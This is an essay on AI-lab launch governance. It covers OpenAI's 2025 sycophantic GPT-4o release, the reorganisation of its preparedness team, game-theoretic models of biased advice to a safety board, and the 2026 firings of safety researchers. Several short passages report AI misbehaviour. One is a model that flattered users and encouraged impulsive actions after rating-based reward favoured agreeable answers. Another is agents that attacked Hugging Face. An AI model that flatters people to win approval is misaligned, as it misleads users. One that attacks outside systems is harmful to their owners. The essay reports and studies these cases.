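In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished rolling it out on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to launch in unusual detail.

OpenAI's standard tests of the new version had mostly given good results. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users, the people who received it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before release, had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please) for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but its launch process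 had no test for it. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable test results and launched the new version.

The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it later said can favour agreeable answers. The A/B tests also used those ratings, along with other measures of user preference and usage. So OpenAI had trained the model partly to win approval and then treated approval as a reason to release it. The expert testers were a more independent check, but they could not quantify the problem.

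Commentators disagree about how bad the decision was. The newsletter Interconnects describes a fairly extensive process with hundreds of signals to check, and notes how risky it feels to rely on qualitative judgments about a model. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the lack of a sycophancy test and the testers' doubts as signs that OpenAI released the update too early. Both could be right, because a choice can be understandable given the evidence a company has, even if the company should have gathered better evidence first.

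The case is poor evidence of selective disclosure, because the testers voiced their doubts and the decision-makers considered those doubts. The decision-makers may have preferred the user data because they wanted the launch, or because hundreds of measurements seemed more reliable than a few impressions. OpenAI's account does not name them or their units. If the company had ever held back an update that testers liked because its user ratings were poor, that would suggest it trusted numbers in general, not only those that favoured a launch.

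A register of required tests would not have caught the problem either, because sycophancy was not on the list. OpenAI did test for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but it had mostly used those tests to track progress, not to block releases. It has since promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. That gives testers' doubts more weight, if the testers feel free to express them.

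### The preparedness team

OpenAI may have since changed who prepares the evidence on severe risks. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. According to Constantin's (2026) account of the report in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks.

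OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. It told Constantin and Engadget (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026) that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. All report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. OpenAI and the newspaper agree that senior staff now lead the work by subject, but disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists.

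The new arrangement could improve the evidence, since a cyber specialist working alongside other cyber specialists may design better tests. It could also give the specialist a second loyalty if the team also builds or trains the model, because a bad result would then create problems for close colleagues. Someone whose only job is to measure risk has little reason to care whether a particular model launches on time. The shared reporting line to the head of safety offers some protection, but how much depends on each research leader's other responsibilities, which OpenAI has not explained.

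Dividing the work also makes it easier to miss a risk that spans two subjects. Constantin writes that no single team now has the whole picture. Jain could still combine the findings, but she would depend on each leader to pass on the parts that matter. Selective disclosure could therefore arise again inside the safety organisation.

OpenAI's handling of Astra is evidence against the worst interpretation, because people inside the company could evidently still deliver very unwelcome news. On 1 September, about a month after the reported break-up, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first time the company had given any model that rating. The finding was unwelcome because, under the 2025 framework, a Critical model needs sufficient safeguards even during development. The Free Press Journal had reported in August that many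 research workloads related to Astra or to cybersecurity were on hold until they met a tougher security standard.

However, the company reached that finding soon after its agents attacked Hugging Face, when understating a model's hacking ability would have been especially hard to defend. A borderline result on a less prominent model would be a better test of the new arrangement. To judge such a result, the SAG would need to know who chose the tests, who wrote each part of the report and which of those people also worked on the model.

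## When members shade their advice deliberately

An executive can check a test score, but not a board member's judgment that the remaining risk is moderate or that a safeguard will stop a skilled attacker. Honest experts disagree about such judgments, so nobody can prove that a member is deliberately understating a risk.

Economists call claims like these "cheap talk", because they take no money or effort to make and nobody can verify them. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In the model, an adviser knows more than the decision-maker and wants a slightly different decision. Both think strategically, and each understands the other's motives. The model's adviser shades advice only on purpose, while real people also do it without noticing.

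### Why exact reports fail and rough ones survive

Suppose that a launch carries a risk somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A board member knows the value and the chief executive doesn't. After hearing from the member, the executive chooses a response on the same scale, where 0 is an unrestricted launch and 1 is no launch at all. (The scale continues below 0, to allow for steps such as bringing the launch forward.)

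The executive wants the response to equal the risk, and loses the square of any gap between them, so an error of 0.2 is four times as bad as an error of 0.1. The member wants the response to be lower than the risk by a fixed amount, b, and loses the square of any gap from that lower target. The executive knows the member's bias, b.

Suppose a member wants the executive's response to be b = 0.05 below the risk the member sees, and the executive believes every number the member gives. A member who sees a risk of 0.70 then reports 0.65. An executive who expects this will add 0.05 to every report. The member should then report 0.60, the executive should add 0.10, and so on, without the two ever settling on how to interpret an exact number.

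Advice given in rough categories can stay honest even when members are willing to shade it, because a member who may only say "low", "moderate" or "high" cannot shade the truth slightly. For example, a member who sees a risk of 0.90 might want a response of 0.85. If "high" leads to a response of 0.93 and "moderate" to one of 0.70, the member does better by honestly saying "high", since 0.93 is closer to 0.85.

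Crawford and Sobel proved that advice in such a situation always takes this form in equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour that neither side could improve on by changing only their own part. The adviser reveals which interval the truth lies in and nothing more. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one. The theorem itself stands.)

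A short calculation gives the intervals. The executive answers each word with the midpoint of its interval. A member who sees a risk exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two words, so the response that this member wants has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. It does so only if the lower interval is wider than the upper one by 4b. Each interval is therefore 4b wider than the one above it. With N intervals, these extra widths add up to 2N(N − 1)b, and they have to leave some room on the scale for the narrowest interval. The largest number of distinct credible messages is therefore the largest N for which

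2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so three messages survive.

| Message | Risks it covers | Share of launches | Executive's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.53 | 53% | 0.27 |
| "Moderate" | 0.53 to 0.87 | 33% | 0.70 |
| "High" | 0.87 to 1 | 13% | 0.93 |

### What "low risk" is worth

An executive who hears "low risk" from this launch-minded member learns little, because the member would say the same about a harmless update and a launch with a risk of 0.5. "High risk" from the same member is more precise, because it covers an interval a quarter as wide. A member who wants the launch has no reason to exaggerate its danger, so when the product member in the five-member example says that the risk is high, the chief executive should take it very seriously.

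The advice is still worth having overall. Without it, the executive responds with 0.5 every time, and the average squared error is 0.083. With it, the average squared error falls to 0.016, a reduction of about four-fifths. The general formula for the average squared error with advice is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The executive discounts each message correctly, and the average response equals the average risk, so the shading doesn't mislead the executive, but it does leave out detail. The member also loses, because the response is often far from what the member wanted. The member's average loss is 0.018, compared with 0.0025 for a member bound to report the exact risk. A product leader therefore has a selfish reason to welcome rules that make their own advice more believable, if anyone can design such rules.

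As the bias grows, the member can credibly send fewer distinct messages. There are two at b = 0.10 and only one at b = 0.25 or more, where the advice carries no information. Even then, the member and the executive both want a stricter response to a more dangerous launch, but the member has no believable way of saying which launches are more dangerous.

Advice can fail even when the bias is small. In one equilibrium, the executive ignores every message, so the member has no reason to choose words with care, and the executive is right to ignore them because they mean nothing. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most messages if they could choose before the member learns the risk. But nothing in the model moves them from a bad equilibrium to a better one, and a board that leadership has ignored for years could plausibly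 be stuck in a bad one.

### Opposed advisers

An executive can compare what the members of a safety review board say, but whether that helps depends on which way the members are biased. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn, both of whom know the truth. They found that consulting both is never better than consulting one if the experts are biased in the same direction, but always better if they are biased in opposite directions.

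On the five-member board, the product and research members both want the launch. Once the chief executive has heard "low risk" from one of them, hearing it from the other adds nothing, though the two opinions can easily look like independent confirmation. A security member who would prefer a delay is more useful. That member has no reason to play down the risk, so their reassurances are more precise than the product member's. If the security member had a bias of 0.05 towards caution, their "low" would cover only risks up to 0.13.

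The executive cannot just combine the two sets of intervals, because each member words their advice differently when the other is also advising. Krishna and Morgan found that hearing from opposed experts still helps. One statement from each is not enough to reveal the whole truth, but a longer debate can reveal it if the experts are able to rebut each other. A chair who closes the discussion after one round of opinions may therefore lose much of the benefit of a divided board.

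Krishna and Morgan's result is harder to apply to a real board because its members know different things, while the experts in the model all have the same information. The research member may have seen a training problem that the product member has never heard of, so a second member who favors launching can still bring new facts.

Members also make mistakes, so two who read the same hacking test differently may both be honest. If experts never erred, a disagreement would prove that at least one of them was shading the truth, and a decision-maker could use the threat of exposure to keep both honest. Lu (2017) analysed several advisers under the requirement that the results hold up when their observations might contain errors. Full revelation was then impossible, but consulting advisers with small, opposite biases was still worthwhile. The biases on a board need to be small because two opposed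 members can tell the executive little if one would approve anything and the other would approve nothing.

Having more advisers can also make each of them exaggerate more. Suppose the executive averages five risk ratings. A member who wants to lower the average by 0.05 has to lower their own rating by 0.25, and members who want to raise it have the same reason to exaggerate. An outsider who saw only the ratings would think the members disagreed far more than they do.

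### Advocates

So far every adviser has known the truth from the start. In practice someone has to look for it, which takes effort, and a member with another job may not bother. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) asks when an organisation should give this work to people who openly take sides.

In their model, evidence may exist for each of two opposing courses of action, and the organisation can base rewards only on its final decision. Suppose that one investigator looks for reasons to launch at once and for reasons to delay by months, and that the default is a limited release. If the investigator finds strong evidence on both sides, the two cancel out and the company goes with the default, just as it would if the investigator had found nothing. So a reward for moving the company away from the default discourages the investigator from looking at the second side after finding something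 on the first, and a reward for staying with the default can go to someone who did no work.

Appointing two opposing advocates largely solves the problem. One gains if the company launches at once and the other gains if it delays, so each has a reason to search hard for evidence that supports their side. The main drawback is that each also has a reason to hide evidence that hurts their side, and the company has to rely on the other advocate to find it.

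People who already care about the outcome need less encouragement to look for evidence. A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, extends the analysis to contracts that reward the information itself and concludes that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when they act as advocates. On this view, a product member's enthusiasm for the launch is useful to the company, provided someone equally motivated argues the other side.

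That condition is hard to meet. The product member in the example can draw on a whole unit for evidence about customers and revenue. An advocate for delay would need staff, access to the model and enough time to run tests, and would have to be able to win without harming their career. If the product member has forty people and the advocate for delay has a free afternoon, the executive will hear a weak case for delay and may mistake the gap in resources for evidence that the risk is low.

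### Letting the member decide

An executive who cannot get the full truth out of a member can instead let the member decide. Delegating means giving up control, but it avoids the loss of information that comes with keeping the decision. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared delegating with asking for advice and found that delegating is better unless the conflict between the executive's and member's interests is large relative to the executive's uncertainty.

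In the example with uniform risk, a member who makes the decision always chooses a response that is too low by b, so the executive loses b². If the executive keeps the decision, the loss is the variance in the risk that remains after hearing the member's advice.

| Bias (b) | Credible messages | Executive's loss with advice | Executive's loss if the member decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
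| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

When a member's bias toward launch (b) is 0.05, the executive does six times better by letting the member decide than by taking the member's advice. Taking advice is better only when b exceeds about 0.29. At that level the advice contains no information, so the executive is choosing between the member's judgement and a guess.

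The table does not show that developers should let product leaders approve their own launches. It includes only the executive's losses, though much of the harm from a dangerous launch would fall on other people. It also rates a response that is too lax as no worse than one that is too strict by the same amount, which is hard to accept when the risk is a biological weapon.

The same arithmetic also gives an argument for delegating to someone more cautious. Suppose that the best response for the public equals the risk, that the executive and the product member both want a response 0.05 lower, and that the safety member wants what is best for the public. The product member has no bias relative to the executive and can report the exact risk, while the safety member does have one and can credibly send only three different messages. The executive could therefore be right to find the product member's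 advice clearer and more useful, yet still launch with too few safeguards. If only the safety member knows the risk, letting that member decide would give the executive a smaller loss (0.0025) than asking for advice (0.016), and would give the public no loss.

Dessein also found that a decision-maker who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates completely, unless the conflict is extreme. Someone who expects a veto proposes what the decision-maker will accept, so the advice is shaded again. OpenAI's leadership can decide without the SAG, which gives it more power than a veto would, so the group has strong reason to consider what leadership will accept.

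Two later results weaken the case for delegation. First, *Accept or reject* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) found that when a decision has only two options and the decision-maker has no information of their own, advice and delegation lead to the same outcome. Suppose that risk is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the executive would launch whenever it is below 0.5 and the member whenever it is below 0.6. The member recommends every launch with a risk below 0.6. The average risk in those cases is 0.3, so the executive follows the recommendation, even in the tenth of all cases where the risk is between 0.5 and 0.6 and the executive would have refused had they known it. The member effectively makes the decision, and a larger bias means that more bad projects are accepted. For a yes-or-no decision, a purely advisory board could therefore be about as powerful as one that decides.

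The other result comes from *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2019), which models an expert who chooses what to investigate. An expert who also makes the final decision finds out which action suits them best and takes it. An expert who has to persuade someone else knows that the listener will discount such self-serving research, and so may have a reason to study questions that matter equally to both. A product leader with the power to launch might study what customers want, while one who has to convince a sceptical executive might also study how the model could fail.

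### Managers loyal to their divisions

In all of these models, the advisers know about a single risk that everyone cares about. But a member from product or security also brings facts about their own unit, such as how long customers will wait or how much work a break-in would cause. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) models a company with two divisions. Each manager privately knows the conditions in their own division and cares more about its profits than about the other's. The company wants each division's decision to suit local conditions and fit with what the other division does.

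If headquarters makes both decisions, each manager exaggerates the adjustment their division needs, because they expect headquarters to grant only part of it in order to coordinate the two decisions. The exaggeration gets worse as coordination becomes more important. If the managers decide for themselves, they tell each other more as coordination becomes more important, because each is harmed by a clash that the other could have avoided. Alonso and colleagues conclude that leaving the decisions to the divisions can be better even when coordination matters a lot, as long as the managers are not too partial to their own units.

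Some of a safety review board's work looks like this. If the product team needs a launch date and the security team needs time to prepare, their members on the board may reach a better plan by talking to each other than by each sending the chief executive an exaggerated account. This works because a bad plan hurts both teams. Neither is harmed much if the model helps a stranger break into a hospital's network, so the result doesn't support letting the two teams settle the question of residual risk between themselves.

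### Liars in the laboratory

People in experiments are more honest than these models predict, though not in the cases where it matters most. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, paired volunteers as managers and workers. The manager chose one of three projects, but only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of them, both earned most from the same project. In the fourth, the manager's best project paid the manager 120 points and the worker 10, the worker's best project paid the reverse, and a compromise paid each of them 80. The chance of this conflict was 25%, 40% or 60%, depending on the session.

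When interests coincided, workers mostly told the truth. When interests conflicted, they admitted it in only 2%, 7% and 12% of cases, in order of rising conflict. Their messages still carried information when the chance of conflict was 60%, although in theory they should have carried none. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between the true situation and the message was 0.67, only a little lower than the 0.74 when conflict was rare. But managers became more wary, and the association between the message and their choice of project fell from 0.75 to 0.41.

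Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a few managers who take messages at face value may be enough to give calculating workers a reason to keep their messages meaningful and to lie only in the situation where it benefits them. They do not think that most workers were honest or most managers gullible.

A member's good record on a safety review board is weaker evidence of candour than it looks. A product member and a chief executive agree about most launches, because most are plainly harmless and a few are plainly too dangerous. The product member can rate those launches accurately for years and still shade the rating of one that is close to the threshold.

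The managers could also delegate the decision, with or without limits on the worker's choice. When they had to delegate, they left all three projects open in 66% of cases if conflict was rare, but in only 13% if it was common. This was sensible, because when interests conflicted, workers who could choose freely took their own favourite at least three-quarters of the time. A company could similarly let its board choose between a limited release and a delay, but rule out an unrestricted launch. When managers could choose between delegating and asking for advice, however, their choice showed no significant, consistent relationship with how closely interests matched.

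The volunteers played anonymously for modest sums, with a randomly chosen partner in each round. Colleagues who know each other might lie less, or might find it harder to tell an unwelcome truth.

### How well the models fit a safety board

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the executive knows each adviser's bias, but a real executive often has to guess. This matters because the same rating means different things from different members. "Low risk" corresponds to an average risk of 0.27 from a member who leans towards launching by 0.05, and of 0.07 from one who leans equally far towards caution. Declaring ties helps the executive interpret the advice but doesn't make it honest. Chung and Harbaugh concluded from a laboratory experiment that openness about an expert's incentives can improve communication but need not produce unbiased advice.

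Safety specialists, like product leaders, can shade their advice. They may be blamed for a disaster but not for a needless delay, and a frightening assessment can help them win staff and budget. "High risk" from such a member is therefore a less precise message than "low risk". The same member may also exaggerate the risk on one question and understate it on another. The safety member in the five-member example might overstate what the model can do in a hacking test and, an hour later, overstate the strength of a safeguard that their own team built. An executive who assumed that this member was always cautious would misread the second opinion.

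Unlike the adviser in the basic model, board members give advice repeatedly, so a member who shades too often may lose influence. This check is limited because major launches are rare and their outcomes are a poor test of the advice. If the company heeds a warning and nothing bad happens, nobody can tell whether the warning was correct or needless. Concern for reputation can even make an honest member less candid. A safety member who fears that colleagues see them as an alarmist may keep quiet about a surprising danger so that colleagues will believe the next warning.

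Board members also find lying unpleasant or risky, and others can check some of their claims against test results. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who has something to lose by lying. The adviser still slants their advice, but the decision-maker can undo part of the slant, and how much information gets through depends on how much the adviser stands to lose. A written rating that a colleague might later compare with the test data is probably riskier to falsify than a remark in a meeting.

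Test results also limit how much damage a biased adviser can do. In Crawford and Sobel's model, how much a member can credibly tell the executive depends on the size of the member's bias relative to the range of risks the executive still thinks possible. Suppose a retest narrows the risk from anywhere between 0 and 1 to between 0.6 and 0.8. A member with a bias of 0.05 can no longer say anything credible about where in that range the risk lies, because the bias is now a quarter of the range. But the executive's average squared error is only 0.003, compared with 0.016 with the member's advice and no retest. If the three-week retest in the five-member example narrowed the range that much, it would be worth more to the chief executive than the opinion of even a mildly biased member.

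## How loyalty and fear of reprisal affect judgement

The product member in the five-member example could give biased advice unintentionally. After months of planning the launch, the member might sincerely decide that the hacking test was faulty and call the risk low. The security member might correctly decide that the risk is serious but say nothing because of the promotion in the spring.

The chief executive gets bad advice in both cases, but a remedy for one may not work for the other. A believable promise that nobody will suffer for speaking up could help the security member, but it would not help the product member, who is already saying what they think.

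### Experts who scored the same files

Some of the best evidence that a tie to one side can change a professional's judgement comes from the criminal courts. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files and score the offenders on two standard risk-assessment tools. They led some experts to believe that the prosecution had hired them, and others that the defence had. Neal (2016) points out in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* that nothing else differed between the two groups and that the experts thought the case was real.

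Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that large means a randomly chosen expert from the prosecution group would rate the same offender as riskier than one from the defence group about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The gaps were smaller on the tool based mostly on facts, such as age and past convictions, than on the one that requires judgements about personality. Deciding whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk is much more like judging personality than counting convictions.

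The experts had no history with the side they thought had hired them. A research member who has spent a year on a model has a much stronger tie, so the effect on a safety review board could be larger. It could also be smaller, because a court expert knows that the other side can hire an expert too, while a board member is supposed to advise the whole company. The experiment does not show whether the experts knew they were favoring the client. Some may have deliberately given the client a useful score.

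An experiment on bargaining helps to separate the two explanations. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave 94 pairs of students the evidence from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, each student privately predicted what a real judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. Half the pairs learned their roles before reading the evidence and half afterwards.

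Among pairs who knew their roles first, the students playing the motorcyclist predicted an award nearly $19,000 higher than those playing the driver. When pairs learned their roles later, the gap was about $7,000, and the share who failed to settle fell from 28% to 6%.

By the time they made their predictions, all the students knew their roles and had the same reasons to exaggerate. Deliberate exaggeration therefore doesn't easily explain why it mattered whether they learned their roles before or after reading the evidence. Students who already had a side seem to have read the evidence differently. The size of the effect may not carry over to a board, because the students had money at stake against each other and were not professionals advising a third person. But the timing is still a problem for the research member, who always knows whose model the Capabilities Report describes before reading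 it.

In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) asked participants to value a company while acting for one side of a sale, then compared their public valuations with their private judgements. The public valuations favoured that side, and so did the private judgements, even when participants had a clear incentive to be objective. Moore and colleagues concluded that the participants believed their own biased assessments.

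Loyalty seems to affect the judgement of professional auditors too. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore described a study of 139 auditors who judged five ambiguous sets of accounts. On average, the auditors were 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules if they imagined that the company being audited had hired them. Because the auditors only imagined having a client, the study leaves out both the pressure to keep a real one and the lawsuits and second reviews that might restrain a real auditor.

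Ratings written down before a meeting would miss this kind of slant, because the member's private rating would already be too low.

### Why members don't notice

*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* lists several ways an expert can come to favour a client without meaning to. Working for one side can make the expert feel part of a team. The expert may also develop tunnel vision, stressing evidence that fits the team's position and disregarding evidence that doesn't. On a safety review board, tunnel vision could lead the research member to look much harder for faults in a worrying test than in a reassuring one.

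People are not good at noticing bias in their own judgement. According to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, forensic evaluators see more bias in their colleagues' judgements than in their own, and they tend to name willpower and introspection as remedies. So if the research member sincerely reports having put the project out of mind, the chief executive has learned very little about whether it influenced the member's judgement.

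Ending the tie might not remove the slant either, because people choose their work partly to suit views they already hold. Neal asked forensic psychologists how they felt about the death penalty and whose requests they would accept in capital cases. Her analysis covers 206 who practised in places with the death penalty and answered fully. Of these, 140 would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court, and 42 would refuse all three. Another 18 would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and they were the most opposed to the death penalty, with an average support score of 2.0 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.3 among those who would work for anyone. (Not one psychologist would work for the prosecution but refuse the defence.)

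Only 36% of the psychologists returned Neal's survey, and the group of 18 is small. Still, something similar probably happens inside AI developers. People who are relaxed about the risks may prefer to build products, and people who are worried may prefer a safety team. If so, a product leader who moves to another unit before joining the board will have a new reporting line but the same outlook, which isn't necessarily mistaken. Loyalty would then not account for all the differences between units, and a rule against members judging their own unit's work would leave some of those differences in place.

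### What candour can cost

A member who reaches an unwelcome conclusion still has to decide whether to voice it. Pay and promotion are the everyday pressures, because a manager decides them regularly and with a lot of discretion. Dismissal is rarer but does the member much more harm.

Company shares add to the pressure on members not to object to a launch. In a hypothetical example, a member owns $1 million in shares outright and will receive another $1 million only by staying at the company. If a three-week delay lowered the share price by 0.5%, the member would lose $10,000 across both holdings. If objecting raised the member's chance of dismissal by two percentage points, the expected loss from the unearned shares alone would be $20,000. Unlike the loss from a delay, which falls on every shareholder, the risk of dismissal falls only on the member who objects. Shares can also encourage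 caution, since a disaster could lower their value by far more than 0.5%.

The security member also has to consider whether speaking up would achieve anything. Suppose an objection has a 10% chance of stopping the launch and a 5% chance that the member would lose the promotion because of it. Speaking up is then worthwhile if stopping the launch matters to the member at least half as much as the promotion. If the chance of stopping the launch is only 1%, stopping it has to matter at least five times as much. Leaders can therefore silence people by ignoring them, without threatening anybody.

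OpenAI employees may have experienced this. In a letter of 29 October 2026, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives described a warning that two employees gave executives months before the attack on Hugging Face. According to the letter, the employees said the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the lawmakers took this account from The New York Times. The two employees were evidently not too afraid to speak, but colleagues who heard about the reply might reasonably have wondered whether it was worth raising future concerns.

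### The 2024 exit agreements

An adviser whom leaders keep ignoring can resign and explain why in public. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that OpenAI had made this very expensive. It required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to disclose confidential information or criticise the company. Those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned, often most of their total pay. OpenAI had used the agreements since at least 2019. They became public because a researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and told Piper about them.

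OpenAI apologised, said that it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and released most former employees from the promise not to criticise it. But Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who is very critical of the company, claimed that as of July 2025 OpenAI still had the power to forbid former employees from selling their shares. That would matter a great deal to someone whose wealth was mostly in shares they could not freely sell.

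The agreements applied to people who were leaving, but they could also affect people who stayed. A member deciding whether to oppose a launch has to consider that the dispute could end in resignation. If resigning means losing most of several years' pay or never being able to discuss the dispute, it is safer not to object.

In June 2024, a group of former OpenAI researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop using broad confidentiality agreements. Several current employees signed anonymously because they feared reprisals, as OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024) reported. Their anonymity is good evidence that they were afraid, though not that OpenAI would have punished them.

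### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026. They disagree with OpenAI about why it fired them. There is no public sign that any of them belonged to the SAG or another safety review board, but the case is relevant because SAG members and the people who prepare the SAG's evidence also work for OpenAI.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni described their work. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out while solving a problem. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, also took part in that investigation. Wang co-led the work on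 safety cases and coined the term "pacing", which a petition for slower AI development adopted. The three wrote that 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition.

All three researchers in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* had publicly expressed alarm. The article quotes a post in which Korbak called himself "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and said he was very happy to be allowed to say so.

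The dismissals grew out of a leak inquiry, according to a Wall Street Journal report also published by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, The Information claimed that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security staff called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones.

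The investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with the Hugging Face investigation. They found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and all three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company.

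Each researcher remembers being given a different reason. The table draws on their letter and their later statements, which The Indian Express (2026) and The Financial Express also covered.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Communicating with an outside party through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave him no details and nothing in writing |
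| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI gives a different account. On the day of the dismissals, it told the news agency AFP that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. On 9 October, after the researchers published their letter, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything the letter mentioned. They said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out",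 and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. The company later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but has not publicly explained what the misconduct was.

A spokeswoman added that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, which makes the reason Wang remembers harder to understand.

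In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin thinks the explanations for the dismissals were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person although the meetings took place at the same time. The differences alone don't prove much, since one leak inquiry can uncover three separate breaches. OpenAI's refusal to give details is also hard to interpret. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and thezvi accepts that a company with good reasons for a dismissal might be unable to publish them.

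A comparison with other employees would be more informative. Retaliation would look more likely if people with no record of safety advocacy had used disappearing messages for work and kept their jobs, and less likely if OpenAI had fired product staff for the same conduct.

Both accounts could also be partly true. Safety researchers who work with outside evaluators have far more chances to break a rule about sensitive information than people who never speak to outsiders. If a company suddenly enforced such rules strictly, it would affect those researchers most, even if it did not object to their views. The letter's description of the summer fits this possibility, because the three say OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation.

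### Fear among those who stayed

The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. They argued that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They wrote that if conduct that was normal in September could get someone fired in October, everyone left at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed. They asked the company to keep its models' reasoning readable, set clear rules for working with outsiders, and keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors.

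Most of the public evidence for the chilling effect comes from the three themselves. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues had said they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He was in a good position to hear this, but he was also in a dispute with the company, and frightened employees are unlikely to confirm it publicly. OpenAI's research leaders replied that employees debate safety every day, often very critically. That may be true of most employees but not of the few who know about a particular problem.

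A chilling effect can occur even if OpenAI didn't retaliate. An employee who hasn't seen the evidence knows only that three outspoken colleagues lost their jobs and that the company won't explain why. If this employee thinks there is a one-in-four chance that their colleagues' advocacy was the reason, they might well keep quiet, even though they think the company is probably telling the truth.

OpenAI had also faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner had worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers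 Over Signal Chats*. thezvi adds that Aschenbrenner believes he was really fired for taking security concerns to the directors. An employee who believes him will be less inclined to believe OpenAI now.

OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. As thezvi points out, the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, so the statement offers little reassurance. Clear written rules would be more convincing, because employees could hold the company to them.

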